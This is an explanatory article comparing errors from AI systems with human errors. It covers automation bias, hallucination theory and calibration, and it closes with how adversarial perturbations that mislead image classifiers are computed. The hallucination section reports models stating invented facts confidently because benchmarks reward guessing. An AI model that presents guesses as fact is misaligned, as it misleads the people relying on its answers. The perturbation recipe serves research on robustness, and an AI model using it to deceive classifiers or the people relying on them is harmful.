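# Are wrong outputs from AI systems a special risk? Machine error compared with human error and over-trust in automated advice

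## The question, and what has to be compared

Language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose, now give advice in offices, clinics and homes. Like people, they make mistakes, and researchers disagree about whether these mistakes are a new kind of risk or more of an old one. The disagreement is partly about how machines go wrong and partly about how people respond when they do.

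Suppose a nurse on a children's ward has to give dipyrone, a painkiller, to a child weighing 10 kg. The order is for 10 mg per kilogram, so the child needs 100 mg. The bottle holds 1.25 g in every 5 ml, or 250 mg per millilitre, so the right volume is 0.4 ml. The nurse is busy and asks a colleague, who misplaces the decimal point and answers 4 ml. If the nurse gives that amount, the child gets ten times the ordered dose.

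Now suppose the nurse types the question into a program and gets the same answer, 4 ml. The overdose does the same damage. Any difference lies in how likely each source was to be wrong, whether the nurse was on guard against this kind of mistake, whether anything prompted a second look, and how many other wards got the same answer that day. The nurse may know that the colleague is ten hours into a shift, and can hear hesitation in the colleague's voice. The program does not tire, but one fault in it can affect every ward that uses it.

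The dipyrone sum comes from a real test. In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025) gave it and eight other questions to 101 nurses from children's and neonatal departments, and to three language models from mid-2024. The nurses averaged 93%. ChatGPT-4o and Claude got all nine right. Llama 3 8B, a small model, scored 67%, and all its wrong answers were doses that were too low. The test used simple sums with every figure supplied, which is very different from working on a ward at night, and newer models have since replaced all three. Still, the models' scores differed from each other by more than the best models' scores differed from the nurses' average, so treating AI as a single category is too coarse for this comparison.

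### Three positions

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that AI errors differ in kind from human ones. People have built protections around the mistakes they know humans tend to make. Casinos rotate their dealers because long repetition causes mistakes, and hospital staff mark the limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models make mistakes in other places, scattered across subjects and with no loss of confidence to signal them. They distinguish these mistakes by "their weirdness", not their frequency or severity. On this view, an answer that no colleague would give and no existing check is designed to catch is a greater worry than a misplaced decimal point, which hospitals have long experience with.

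That is an empirical claim, and Schneier and Sanders allow that it could weaken. They grant that some odd behaviour of language models has human parallels, since both models and survey respondents change their answers when the wording changes. They also grant that the old protections apply wherever the mistakes are human-like.

The continuity view starts from the person who receives the advice. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, notes that researchers recognised the dangers of relying on automation decades ago, largely through work in aviation and health care. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey used studies from aviation, medicine and the military to explain over-reliance by how people ration their attention. If that explanation is right, the kind of system giving the advice matters rather little.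 *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, directly compares chatbots' fabrications with an older finding that clinicians accepted a computer's false reading of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases.

The continuity view in this form is that the mechanism is old. That doesn't mean the amount of harm stays the same, and the works that supply the evidence don't claim it does. *Michael is better than Mehmet* allows that a higher degree of automation may increase the danger, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* singles out fluent explanations as making a language model's advice more credible.

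A third view is that the risk arises because users can't check the output, whatever the origin of the error. Stein's *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay whose byline also credits three AI tools, compares chatbots with early satellite navigation, which sent a few drivers into lakes. Stein argues that no map is perfect and that the trouble was drivers who had stopped looking at the road. This fits the continuity view, but Stein adds that over-trust now affects people who lack the knowledge that used to limit it. A pilot can cross-check the instruments, and a physician can usually recognise an implausible recommendation, but someone who asks a chatbot about a contract may have no idea what a sound answer looks like and may never learn that the answer was bad.

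The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research for governments, draws on all three. It grants that professionals also make mistakes, but gives four reasons for treating AI failures as a distinct concern: their novelty, their potential scale, the difficulty of predicting when they will occur, and users' readiness to believe answers that sound confident. Novelty and unpredictability are properties of the errors, while scale comes from how organisations deploy the system and misplaced belief comes from the user. Someone could consistently accept some of these reasons and reject others, which is one reason the debate rarely divides into two clear sides.

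### Terms

A *wrong output* is an answer, classification, recommendation or figure from a system that is false or unfit for the use someone makes of it. The program's 4 ml is a wrong output, and so is a correct adult dose when the patient is a child. A *hallucination* is a wrong output in which a language model states something invented as if it were fact, such as a dosing guideline that nobody published.

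*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the nurse draws up 4 ml because the program gave that figure. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. The nurse would make this error by working out 4 ml unaided, entering it in the ward's prescribing system and taking the lack of a warning as approval.

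*Over-trust* means relying on a source, whether a colleague or software, more than its accuracy on the task warrants. One bad outcome isn't enough to show over-trust, because following a source that is right 99 times in 100 can be sensible and still sometimes end badly.

Judging whether reliance is misplaced requires looking at how people respond to both good and bad advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. When the physician had been wrong and the model was right, physicians switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. Both figures would be 100% if physicians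 relied on the model only when it was right, and the second would be zero if they always deferred to it. The physicians were clearly able to tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the model contradicted it with a wrong one.

*Calibration* is how closely a source's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated source gives a hundred answers at 90% confidence, about ninety are right, so low stated confidence is a useful cue to check an answer.

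An *undetected error* is one that someone could have caught before acting on the output, but nobody did. An *undetectable error* is one that the person relying on the output could not have found with the time, knowledge and information they had. The same wrong output can be either. A nurse who has the order and the bottle can redo the dipyrone calculation in half a minute. A parent at home who gets "4 ml" from an app, and knows neither the dose per kilogram nor how to work out the volume, has no way to check it.

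### Counting the errors that get through

An error that someone catches in time costs a little work. The errors that matter are the ones that survive, and a simple product counts them:

uncaught errors = N × e × (1 − d)

Here N is the number of decisions, e is the error rate (the share of answers that are wrong) and d is the share of those wrong answers that somebody catches before acting. As an illustration, suppose a person and a machine each make 1,000 decisions. If the person errs in 8% of them and others catch 60% of those errors, 1,000 × 0.08 × 0.40 = 32 errors go uncaught. If the machine errs in only 4% but people catch 20% of its errors, 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.80 = 32 errors go uncaught. The totals are equal because the machine makes half as many errors, but each is twice as likely to go uncaught.

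If people checked the machine as well as they check the person, 16 errors would get through. If the machine's error rate fell below 3.2%, fewer errors would get through than with the person, even if nobody checked the machine. So poor checking can cancel an advantage in accuracy, but only up to a point that depends on the figures for the task.

In these terms, the three positions are mostly arguments about d. Schneier and Sanders expect existing checks to miss errors that follow an unfamiliar pattern. According to the continuity view, people check any automated source less carefully once they have come to rely on it. Stein expects checking to fail where the user lacks the knowledge to do it. None of these positions depends on the machine being wrong more often than a person.

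For human prescribing, an e of 8% is close to published error rates. *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors* cites a review of 65 studies with a median error rate of 7% of items, and a survey of 20 English hospitals that found errors in 8.9% of medication orders. *Safe prescribing training provision for junior doctors* gives a rate of 4.9% of prescriptions for general practice in the UK. Definitions of an error and the resulting rates both vary a good deal between studies. In the review of 65 studies, the middle half of the rates ranges from 2% to 14%.

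The share of errors caught, d, varies even more. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 senior medical students simulated cases, each with one dangerous prescription. With no warning software, the students missed 49.1% of the planted errors, so d was about 51%. When the software correctly flagged the error, they missed 8.3%. When it failed to flag the real error and raised a false alarm over a safe drug, they missed 77.8%, so d was about 22%. A drug reference that could expose the errors was available on screen throughout, so the students could have caught the ones they missed.

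Experienced staff also miss problems. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) had six hospital pharmacists review 40 written cases. The pharmacists found 46% of the planted problems working alone and 61% with a language model, though the difference was not statistically significant. For wrong dosage regimens, the share fell from 52% to 43% with the model. A single value of d for a whole job can therefore hide a category in which people do worse with help.

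The formula has other limits. It gives a missed tenfold overdose the same weight as a harmless duplicate, and it leaves out good advice that people wrongly reject. Because it gives an average, it doesn't show whether the 32 errors occur one at a time or all on the same afternoon. It also treats e and d as independent, although people may well check less as a machine gets more reliable.

### Compared with what

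A machine with a known error rate can look dangerous or welcome depending on what it is compared with. There are at least four possible comparisons: a perfect answer, an average worker, the best expert available, and no help at all. Llama 3 8B does badly on the dosing questions when measured against the answer key, and the nurses fall seven points short of a perfect score. The two larger models score higher than the average nurse. Neither comparison is enough to decide what a parent with no nurse to ask should do.

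Ethan Mollick argued for taking that last situation seriously in *The Best Available Human Standard*, a 2023 essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing. His test is whether the best AI available at a given time and place would do better than the best human who is able to help, and he says that for many people that human "is nobody". The standard is fair to people who will never see an expert, but it is easy to abuse, because an answer can be worse than no answer if it leads someone to act when they would otherwise have waited. Mollick did not think that AI in 2023 could handle health care well or safely.

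The experiment by Chanda and colleagues shows how far the verdict depends on this choice. Physicians got 70.8% of their 736 decisions right unaided and 82.6% right with the model, so wrong answers fell from 215 to 128. That is a large gain over unaided physicians, but 128 wrong answers is still a lot when the standard is a perfect answer. The model's help corrected 110 wrong answers but also overturned 23 right ones. In a clinic, those 23 errors would affect different patients from the 110 who benefited, and the average improvement would not help them.

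The students' results allow a similar calculation. Students did clearly better with working software than with none, and clearly worse when the software was faulty. If the miss rates stayed fixed, the software would have to fail in about 59% of cases before students missed more errors with it than without it. The rates would probably change, since people who saw failures that often would presumably stop relying on the warnings, and the calculation leaves out the harm from false alarms. Still, a tool can be worth having even if vigilance falls steeply when it fails.

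When a machine can do the task alone, its unaided performance is another baseline. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with physicians. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone did very well in an exploratory analysis. In the two later trials, physicians using the model did better than those using conventional resources, but they did not reliably beat the model alone in either trial. The usual remedy for machine error is to have a person check the machine, and these trials give some reason to measure what the person adds before relying on it.

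A comparison also has to measure both sides at the same stage. The dosing test compared nurses' raw answers with models' raw answers, so it gives evidence about e but not d. The prescribing experiment used planted errors, so it measures d but not how often real prescribers or software make errors. Multiplying a rate from one study by a rate from the other would not give the rate for any actual ward. A hospital that wants to know whether software makes dosing safer needs both e and d for the same staff and the same task, with the colleague's answer and the program's answer going through the same checks.

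## How machine errors differ in pattern from human errors

Two sources with the same error rate can need quite different checks, because a check only catches errors where somebody applies it. Schneier and Sanders build their case on this. They say that people make mistakes at the edge of what they know, and that these mistakes cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. Human errors also become more or less frequent with tiredness and distraction. People also tend to have some awareness of what they don't know, and a person who is bad at calculus will often answer "I don't know". Schneier and Sanders contrast this with language models, whose errors are scattered and stated with equal confidence. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to produce the claim that cabbages eat goats.

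The essay dates from January 2025 and relies on examples, not measurements. Researchers have since measured much of what it describes, often on newer models, and their results support some of its claims much better than others.

### Where the errors fall

Language models tend to fail more often on problems that people find harder, but the link is loose. *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, compared human difficulty ratings for maths problems with the average accuracy of language models and found a correlation of −0.52. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy fell in exactly the order in which people rate the problems as harder, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. The measured value leaves room for models to fail many problems that people find easy and solve many that people find hard.

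*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that the order of question difficulty can be much the same for models as for humans, but the similarity varies widely between subjects and between tests. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that questions students find difficult are often trivial for models.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pools results on models that grade pupils' short answers, finds that disagreement between human graders doesn't reliably predict where the models grade badly. People disagree when an answer is ambiguous or the marking scheme is vague, whereas models often fail because of children's spelling or the way software splits text before the model processes it. A school that sends a second marker only the answers people are likely to disagree about would therefore miss many of the model's failures.

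The most detailed comparison uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, then applies it to a new grid. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared answers from over 1,700 people with those of two reasoning models, one of them at three settings. People and models mostly struggled with different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, human and model success rates correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 among the models.

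Yet when people and models did fail, their errors looked alike. For each puzzle, LeGris and colleagues took a program that solves it, had a language model propose small edits, and kept an edited program only if it gave exactly the same wrong answer as a person or a model. They reproduced about half of the human errors and 51% to 63% of the machine errors this way. In one puzzle, the solver has to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which turns red. Many people coloured the rightmost shape red instead, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Models took shortcuts of this sort too. Picking the wrong feature was the most common fault for both, accounting for 45% of the reproduced human errors and 43% to 64% of the reproduced machine errors. LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human from machine errors on the same puzzle, but the classifiers did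 little better than chance for the two most accurate model settings.

This is fairly strong evidence that machine errors are not entirely unlike human errors, though the method is biased towards this result. It can only reproduce errors a few edits away from the right solution, so the strangest errors are the most likely to be missing from the sample.

Machine errors follow patterns that only partly match what people find difficult. Bengio and colleagues use the word "jagged" for models that excel at hard tasks and fail at some simpler ones, such as counting the objects in a picture. Some of these failures have ordinary explanations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter.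 DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word out and got the right answer.

In practice, though, Schneier and Sanders are mostly right for someone checking the output. A checker who focuses on the questions that people find hard will sometimes look in the wrong place.

### Measuring whether two judges fail on the same items

Accuracy alone can't show whether people and machines fail on the same items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, written κ (kappa):

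κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two judges agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often they would agree by chance if their errors were independent. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they agree on every item.

Suppose two judges are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the expected agreement is 0.82. If they actually agree on 90% of items, κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. In 100 items, each judge makes ten errors, and on average they share one at κ = 0 and five at κ = 0.44.

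Geirhos and colleagues applied this to image recognition. In their hardest test for machines, each picture had the shape of one object and the surface texture of another. κ was 0.331 between pairs of people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network of the time, so the network's errors overlapped with people's barely more than chance would predict. The networks' errors overlapped far more with each other, with a κ of 0.711 between ResNet-50 and a network modelled on the primate brain.

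Those networks are old, but a later test of vision models, *LAION-C* (2025), put agreement with people between 0.15 and 0.45. The newest figures come from *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), which compared how 45 models and ten people identified 80 black silhouettes. The average κ between two people was 0.489. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.589 against the group and GPT-5.5 scored 0.510, so both were about as consistent with people as people are with each other. But Claude Opus 4.8, a later version, scored 0.389, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.319. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, 30 were below the human level of consistency.

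With only 80 images, the intervals around these values are wide. People also differ a lot among themselves, with κ between individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. Silhouettes make agreement easier, because shape is the only cue. Still, the results show that current models can fail on the same images as people, and that errors do not become steadily more human-like as models improve.

Low consistency can make errors easier to catch. If a nurse works out a dose independently and the program makes mistakes on different calculations than the nurse does, their answers will differ whenever one of them is wrong, which prompts a second look. In the example above, both judges are wrong on one item in 100 at κ = 0 and on five at κ = 0.44. The formula understates the benefit of an independent check because it counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. Unfamiliar errors are a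 problem mainly for a checker who skims the answer for the usual kinds of mistake.

### Tiredness and effort

The least controversial claim is that fatigue affects people but not models. Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the order of pictures for each participant, because people may make more errors towards the end of a session.

Reasoning models produce a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, which works a bit like effort, and some let the operator choose how much they produce. LeGris and colleagues ran one such model, GPT-OSS-120B, at three settings on the same puzzles. It got 72% right at high effort, 51% at medium and 25% at low. The kinds of error changed too. At low effort the model used cruder rules, and more of its wrong answers fitted no recognisable category. The human participants averaged 59.9% on a single attempt, so the model did better than them at high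 effort and worse at medium and low.

The signs that an error is likely differ between people and machines. Colleagues can often tell when a nurse is tired, but someone using a chatbot through a company's website may not know how much computing the company has paid for.

Models also give different answers to the same question on different attempts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong. Schneier and Sanders suggest making use of this inconsistency by asking a model the same question in several wordings, which a person would soon tire of answering. Answers that disagree are a sign of guessing, though this check can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time.

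### Why language models state falsehoods with confidence

The birthday example also shows the feature that most worries Schneier and Sanders. The model gave a precise date even though it had been told it could stay silent. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, explain this in two stages.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate the patterns of a huge body of text. Spelling and grammar follow rules, so a model that has seen enough text rarely gets them wrong. But a birthday can't be worked out from a person's name, so the model can learn it only if the text states it, preferably many times. Einstein's birthday appears often, while the birthday of someone with a single obituary appears once, and many people's birthdays never appear. Sentences that give a birthday nearly always contain a date, so a model that imitates them will supply a date even if it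 hasn't learned the right one.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks: producing a true statement, and sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the second task after a fashion, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They prove that a model which sorts badly must also produce errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid statements / invalid statements) − δ

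The sorting test mixes true statements and random errors in equal parts, so a model with no information gets about half of them wrong, and twice that error rate is close to 1. The ratio in the middle is tiny for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which here is how far the model's probabilities are off at the threshold. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise simply rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's training score. A well-calibrated model of this kind therefore has to make things up when facts have no pattern.

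The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives a rough estimate of how often a language model will get facts of that kind wrong. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, one should expect the model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts after pretraining. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

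The result holds even if every sentence in the training text is true, which is never the case in practice. However, it covers only models straight after pretraining, before developers refine them. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answers from a list and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a model trained on Wikipedia counted as hallucinating exactly when it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was correct.

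In the second stage, developers refine the model and judge it by its scores on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. Even a random guess at a calendar date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine were graded this way. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when unsure, so developers have reason to release the one that guesses.

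They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. With t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points, so a model with 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 if it answers, and it should abstain. With t = 0.5, the deduction is 1 point, so the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the model should answer.

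People respond to the same incentive. Students guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff in written ones. To discourage this, several Indian entrance exams deduct marks for wrong answers, as earlier versions of the American SAT did. On this account, a hallucination is rather like an exam bluff. But people also learn outside exams. Someone who invents birthdays at work soon gets embarrassed and learns to say "I'm not sure". Kalai and colleagues argue that models, by contrast, are evaluated almost entirely on exam-like tests.

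This is a good argument for the continuity view, at least about where confident errors come from, though it is still partly an analogy. The mathematics shows that guessing maximises a score, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from the scoring.

### How often models now admit ignorance

If incentives matter, models whose developers reward abstaining should abstain more, and recent test results suggest that models can be made to do so. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) runs AA-Omniscience, a set of about 6,000 difficult factual questions that models may decline to answer. Its published "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and refusals. The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions the model got right.

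The newsletter karozieminski relayed a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5 and an accuracy of 57%, then the highest on the test. The hallucination rate covers only the 43% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly. In 86% of those cases it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, so it answered 37% of all questions wrongly and declined 6%. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right gives 20, which matches the net score in Artificial Analysis's table from April 2026.

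Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36% and a net score of 26. These figures imply that it answered about 46% of questions correctly and 20% incorrectly, and declined to answer the remaining third. It answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-5.5, but about 30% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. Which model is safer depends on what the user does when a model declines to answer.

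In the latest results, from a revised version of the test, Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Argon a hallucination rate of 4%, so it declined nearly every question that it couldn't answer correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 reached an accuracy of 66%. Comparing these numbers with those from April is risky because the test changed, and a model can get a low hallucination rate by declining too many questions. But hallucination rates ranging from 86% to 4% within one year mean that equal confidence in true and false answers is no longer a fixed trait of language models and now varies with how developers build them.

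High accuracy doesn't guarantee caution. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card (the developer's own test report) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for 100 hard questions without web search. The model got 60.1% right, responded that it was unsure on 12.9%, and got the other 27% wrong. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, which here is about 68%.

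Ideally, a model would give a reliable degree of confidence with each answer, which would tell the user more than declining to answer some questions. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart for GPT-4, an older model, whose stated probabilities matched results well after pretraining but less well after later refinement. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* tested whether models could pick out the exam questions they would fail, and the models did hardly better than chance. Kalai and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is correct. So part of the problem may be that this information doesn't reach the answer the user sees.

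### People are confidently wrong too

Schneier and Sanders concede that machine and human errors are similar in several ways. Models favour familiar answers, such as well-known place names, much as people say the first thing that comes to mind. Some models, like people, recall facts from the beginning and end of a long document better than facts from the middle. The wording of a question also affects how both models and people answer it.

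In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested the last of these by giving 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenes with a word missing. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the missing word is either "warmer" or "colder". Nearly everyone gets this right. If the soup is on the table instead, the better answer is "colder", but both people and models often miss it. People also did worse when a painting was north of Ali than when a city was, although the geometry is the same.

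Some models matched the human pattern closely. Gemma-4-12b's accuracy across types of scene correlated with people's at 0.89, although it got only 61% of the items right, compared with 71% for people. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 scored higher, at 87% and 90%, but resembled people less.

In a second experiment, with 70 people, Studdiford and Lupyan gave participants some of the questions they had got wrong to answer again. Many repeated their mistakes, and participants even justified their wrong answers. The scenes leave some room for interpretation, so a few of these answers may be defensible. But people clearly don't always notice when they don't know something, so contrasting hesitant humans with overconfident machines overstates how well people recognize their own ignorance.

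### Error rates side by side

Three of these studies tested people and models on the same items, which allows a fair comparison of e, the error rate.

| Task | People, wrong answers | Models, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles, one attempt (LeGris and colleagues) | 40% | Qwen3.5-27B 19%; GPT-OSS-120B 28% at high effort, 75% at low |
| Naming silhouettes (Athreya and Malladi) | 28% | Claude Opus 4.8 21%; GPT-5.5 24% |
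| Everyday scenes (Studdiford and Lupyan) | 29% | DeepSeek-R1 10%; GPT-5.2 13%; Gemma-4-12b 39% |

The better models make fewer errors than the people in all three tests. But the people were ordinary participants, not specialists, and the silhouette data come from an experiment that showed each picture for only a fifth of a second. A radiographer with time to look would be harder to outperform. The items are also short and self-contained, which suits a model. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems are still bad at recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work, which none of these tests would reveal.

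Error rates for ordinary chatbot use vary widely depending on what is counted. The news site AIgazine, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that on prompts meant to resemble real conversations, 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims were incorrect, while 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. An answer usually makes several claims, so a small error rate per claim can add up to a larger rate per answer. Another AI model with web access graded the answers and could have made errors itself.

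The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC examined AI assistants' answers about news and reported in 2025 that 45% had at least one significant issue. An answer can have a significant issue even if its facts are right, for instance if it credits them to the wrong source, so the share of false answers may be lower. To know whether journalists do better, someone would have to grade their articles by the same criteria.

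## Inputs crafted to mislead machines and people

The errors described so far can occur without anyone provoking them. A *crafted input* is an image, text or signal designed to lead a machine or person to a wrong conclusion. People have long deceived each other this way, for example with forged letters. The best-known kind aimed at machines is the *adversarial perturbation*, a small change to an input, computed to alter a model's classification. It became standard evidence that machines fail in ways people can't, because the altered picture still looks the same to a person.

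### Finding a perturbation

An image classifier is a network that takes in a picture as a list of numbers and gives a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Each number is the intensity of red, green or blue at one pixel, from 0 to 255. Suppose the network correctly classifies a picture x as an elephant, and an attacker wants the answer "clock" instead. The attacker looks for a list of changes, δ, that solves this problem:

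maximise p(clock | x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every number i in the picture

The limit ε keeps the change to the picture small. With ε = 2, no pixel value changes by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard search. Changing one number in the image by one level makes "clock" very slightly more or less probable. The attacker calculates which direction helps for every number at once, moves each one slightly in its direction while staying within ε, and repeats.

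Such small changes work because there are so many of them. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. In a simplified example, suppose that moving any one of them by one level shifts the network's score for "clock" by 0.0001. Moving all of them by two levels, each in the direction that raises the score, shifts it by about 30. Random speckle of the same strength mostly cancels out and would typically shift the score by less than 0.1. A network that is accurate despite ordinary noise can therefore still give a wrong answer when someone has computed the noise to cause one.

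Researchers measure how exposed a network is by its robust accuracy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define this as the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that no δ within the limit can make it misclassify. One network in their study classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0% at ε = 8. Nobody can try every possible δ, so testers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly, which gives an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

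It's hard to think of a human counterpart to those two numbers. Someone who can name the object in 95 out of 100 photographs doesn't get all of them wrong after a faint speckle is added. Veerabadran and colleagues discuss one possible explanation, that networks pick up regularities in pictures that predict the label well but have little to do with what defines the object. People would be much less sensitive to these regularities. But the paper also cites a theoretical argument that if a classifier, human or machine, makes some mistakes on ordinary noisy pictures, there will also be adversarial pictures that fool it. People do make such mistakes, so by this argument adversarial pictures should exist for them too. Only an experiment can show whether the same perturbations affect both people and machines.

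### Testing people on the same pictures

Researchers found in 2018 that perturbations which misled many different vision models also influenced people who saw the pictures only briefly. Veerabadran and colleagues began with a similar experiment on 38 people from their own institute, using a large perturbation (ε = 32). Participants saw a picture for a moment, then a moving high-contrast pattern, and chose between two labels such as "dog" and "cat". For comparison, they also saw pictures with the perturbation turned upside down, which keeps the amount of speckle the same but removes most of the perturbation's effect on vision models. People chose the wrong label more often when the perturbation was the right way up, by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points.

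A perturbation that large may cover up useful parts of the picture. Another 50 people judged the cats and dogs with no time limit and still got 13.5% wrong, compared with 8.9% when the perturbation was flipped. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore accept that hiding parts of the picture could explain some of the effect.

Their next three experiments had no time limit and used much smaller perturbations, with ε from 2 to 16. About 390 people took part in each. They saw two versions of one picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given thing, such as a cat. In the first experiment, both versions showed a cat, with one perturbed to raise the networks' probability for "cat" and the other to lower it. In the second, the picture showed something else, and one version was perturbed towards "cat" while the other had the mirror image of the same perturbation. In the third, the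 two versions were perturbed towards two different wrong classes, so participants might be asked which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

In the first of these experiments, people chose the version the networks favoured about 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing. In the other two, the difference was 5 to 7 points. The bias grew with ε but was measurable even at ε = 2.

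This is good evidence that people are sensitive to the same faint patterns as networks, but not that the perturbations deceive people. Participants had to pick one of two nearly identical pictures, and they could pick either while still knowing that both showed an omelette. When people named single pictures, they made relatively few errors even at ε = 16. The perturbations did change the networks' answers. On the two-picture task at ε = 2, people picked the predicted version 52% of the time, while a network that was not used to compute the perturbations picked it 85.3% of the time.

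Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. People learn from a moving, three-dimensional world and use their eyes for much more than naming objects, and the visual cortex has feedback connections that ordinary classifiers lack. Networks trained on more data, or on several tasks at once, are somewhat harder to mislead. So at least part of the difference may come from how developers build and train classifiers.

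The researchers also worry about the effect a small bias could have across a large population, since software can produce these pictures automatically. They didn't test any practical use. Making a politician's photograph slightly more cat-like is harmless, but it isn't known whether the method could make a face look more trustworthy.

### Can people predict the machine's answer?

People who aren't misled by an input might still be able to see why a network was. That would make the network's errors less alien and give a human checker a better chance of anticipating them. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this mainly with "fooling images", patterns that look meaningless but that a network confidently labels as familiar objects, such as an orange-yellow blob labelled "bagel". Two hundred people saw 48 of these images, each with the network's label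 and a label taken at random from another image, and guessed which label was the network's. They were right 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

People also seemed to do well on harder versions of the task. With all 48 labels on the screen, 88% of participants matched the network more often than chance. When participants simply had to say what the picture showed, using the same 48 labels, 90% did so. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition predicts machine errors better than researchers had assumed.

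Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed those results and found much less agreement between people and the network. The 88% and 90% are shares of participants counted as agreeing with the network, not of answers that matched. A person guessing among 48 labels for 48 pictures would match the network about once, so Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that blindfolded participants would have scored 45% by this method. On average, people agreed with the network on about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% by chance. None of the 335 participants agreed with it on half or more of the pictures.

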